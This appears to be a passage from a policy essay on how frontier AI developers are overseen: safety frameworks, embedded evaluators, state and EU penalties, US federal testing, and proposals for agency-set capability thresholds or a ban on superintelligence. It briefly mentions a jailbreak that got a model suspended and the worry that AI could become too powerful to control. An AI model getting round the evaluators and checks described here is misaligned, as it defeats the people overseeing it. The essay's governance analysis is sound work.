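OpenAI was working on a new framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. Rewriting the rules at such a moment invites suspicion, but OpenAI still used the old framework to rate Astra in September.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the start of December. It still assessed GPT-6.2 Astra against the old High threshold for self-improvement, although the safety reviews it described in November now begin well before release. OpenAI has changed much of its practice before changing its published rules. That is better than the reverse, but no public text shows which of the new practices are binding.

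It is also unclear who at OpenAI looks after the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported the Financial Times' claim that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

A third party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, such as publishing reports on time. An outside review of a Risk Report's substance is mandatory only when the company has significantly redacted the report and a model is "highly capable". A model meets that bar if it could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review and must approve the reviewers.

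These checks make a secret breach harder, but Williams and Freund still say Anthropic largely evaluates itself. Anthropic explained that there were no well-established organisations that could do more. Williams and Freund replied that promising to hire such organisations would help create them.

In September 2026, Amodei made a promise of roughly that kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. OpenAI promised to match the commitment, and by the end of November Amodei had reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

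An evaluator embedded in the company could answer questions that a reader of its reports can't. The evaluator might know that a model failed a test on Monday and that managers proposed a new threshold on Wednesday. The evaluator could also see how often staff raised the alarm and whether a promised restriction applied to everyone.

Mowshowitz thinks the access so far falls short of the promise, though. He believes both companies mean well but have intellectual property to protect, which makes full access difficult and awkward. In *AI #197*, he describes what OpenAI announced as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic's pace of progress had the same problem. Evaluators also have no power to stop a release. If the company can decide what they see and publish, their main influence is the threat to resign or to say that they couldn't do the work.

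Disclosures to investors offer an unexpected check on a company's claims. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see the day training begins, so the six-week delay can't be verified. But Anthropic also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even this sceptical author believes the company delayed something. Prospectus law can punish a company for misleading investors about its safety measures, but it doesn't require the company to have any.

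### What the laws can punish

California's Senate Bill 53 makes voluntary policies enforceable by letting the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The law sets no common minimum for how strict tripwires must be, so a developer with a strict tripwire can be fined for conduct that is legal for a developer with a looser one.

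A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, California might have no case under this rule. Mowshowitz sees the separate document as evidence that companies will write one submission for the law and another "for real". A cautious lawyer would recommend doing so, because each extra promise in the legal document adds liability.

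New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028. If the auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, they will catch violations but miss commitments that are too weak.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act, so a company can't escape it by editing its own policy. But the code of practice leaves developers to define their risk tiers and safety margins, and the Commission would have to argue that a particular choice was inadequate.

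The size of a penalty matters a great deal. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and can launch a month early if it skips a safeguard it promised. If launching early is worth 5 percent of a month's revenue, the developer gains about $83 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is barely more than 1 percent of that gain. The maximum European fine for this developer is $600 million, which outweighs the gain if the developer thinks it has more than about a 14 percent chance of paying it in full. A withdrawal order could cost far more than either fine.

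The US federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers have to release the results or disclose which companies took part. OpenAI submitted Astra and called the process productive, but outsiders could not tell whether the model had passed or whether the tests had a passing standard at all.

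Developers could train their models on test questions, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret. It doesn't justify hiding the standard, which can be published without revealing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to fix the classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409. Federally funded research centres would independently assess the standards, and the government's standards institute would publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners".

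In late September, six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An earlier promise gives some idea of what to expect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR could find only twelve that had published one.

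Compulsory testing doesn't solve the problem unless the tester can act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. Terms such as "critical safety incident" also need precise definitions. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against infrastructure, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

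### Letting an agency set the limit

Amodei now argues that developers should lose some of their control over the limits. He compares AI with aircraft and medicines, whose makers have to meet standards they did not write. He doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because one company that ignored a voluntary rule could endanger everybody.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a federal system that Anthropic had already proposed in June 2026. The system would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. An agency could block or withdraw a model that posed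 an unacceptable risk.

His November essay extends these duties to an earlier point in a model's life. Besides the waiting period before a model helps build its successors, Amodei proposes four principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed testers would examine every frontier model. The government could block releases, internal use and training.
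- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and could stop a company from training or deploying a model above one unless its safety had improved to match.

The last principle would make the tripwire a public rule, so a company could no longer move it just before a launch. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for the thresholds. The essay also doesn't specify how much safety has to improve when capability rises. If a new model is twice as good at hacking, the agency might require its safeguards to let through half as much misuse, or far less if each successful misuse now does more damage. Someone would have to estimate the harm and measure the safeguards, and both results would be uncertain.

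Lifland expects disputes whenever an agency blocks a model, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He still wants the government to have that power, since the alternative is trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits. He prefers a cap on research computation, which is easier to check but would slow even a company with excellent safety work. Amodei's version rewards good safety work but leaves more room for dispute.

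Under Amodei's plan, federal law would set a minimum, and states could be stricter in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for damage caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they followed every rule, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. This liability would help if the agency set a threshold too high, because a company that knew its model was dangerous could not defend itself in court by pointing out that the model was below the threshold.

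### Capture, unchecked power and foreign rivals

An agency can move a limit too, and the companies will lobby it to do so. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn of a federal standard written to suit the industry, which would impose mild disclosure rules and stop states from going further. They cite Washington State, where campaigners wanted to ban police from using facial recognition, but the law that passed with Microsoft's support provided for optional audits.

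Their warning was partly about Amodei, who had just called for regulation in a newspaper article. His current proposal leaves states free to act, so it avoids the feature they feared most. But the thresholds would still depend on expertise held mainly by the companies. Publishing the agency's reasons and the test results would help, as would a rule that delays any loosening, like the one suggested for developers.

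The opposite worry is a regulator with too much freedom. In June 2026, the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable model over a jailbreak and said it could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, objected that no fix was possible, since a model that can write secure code must understand how attackers break insecure code. If he is right, Anthropic could meet the government's condition only by making the model worse at programming.

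The episode is also an argument for legislation, because the government suspended a model without the well-defined administrative process that Amodei wants to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that every decision to block or release a model be reversible and expire after a set time. An expiry date protects a company from an indefinite ban based on weak evidence. For dangerous models, the agency should also be required to test again, so that the block doesn't lapse merely because the agency was busy.

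The problem with the competitor clause also arises between countries. An American law can't bind a Chinese developer, and legislators will come under pressure to relax it when a foreign model catches up. Besides export controls on chips, Amodei wants limits on China's remote use of data centres. These measures may protect the American lead for a time, but they don't settle what the agency should do if the lead disappears. Congress could decide this in advance. For example, it could let the agency relax a threshold only after confirming the foreign model's abilities and publishing its reasons, and only if it keeps the protections that work regardless of what China does. These include safeguards against theft, since stolen weights would help a rival catch up.

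### The case for a ban

Some politicians want a limit that neither companies nor an agency can change. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar argues that slowing down is not enough if the result is a system too powerful for people to control.

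A ban has an advantage over adjustable thresholds, because a company under commercial pressure couldn't get an exception by presenting a persuasive safety argument. Congress could still repeal it, but only by a public vote. However, the forbidden system would be hard to recognise before somebody built it. There is no agreed test for "too powerful to control", and developers' thresholds for that danger are among their least developed. The ban would therefore need its own tripwires, set well below the banned level of capability, and an inspector able to stop a training run. It would require many of the mechanisms that Amodei proposes, along with a fixed end point.

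Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely or how he would find out he was wrong. Before it trains its next model, Anthropic could answer by naming the test results that would change its mind.
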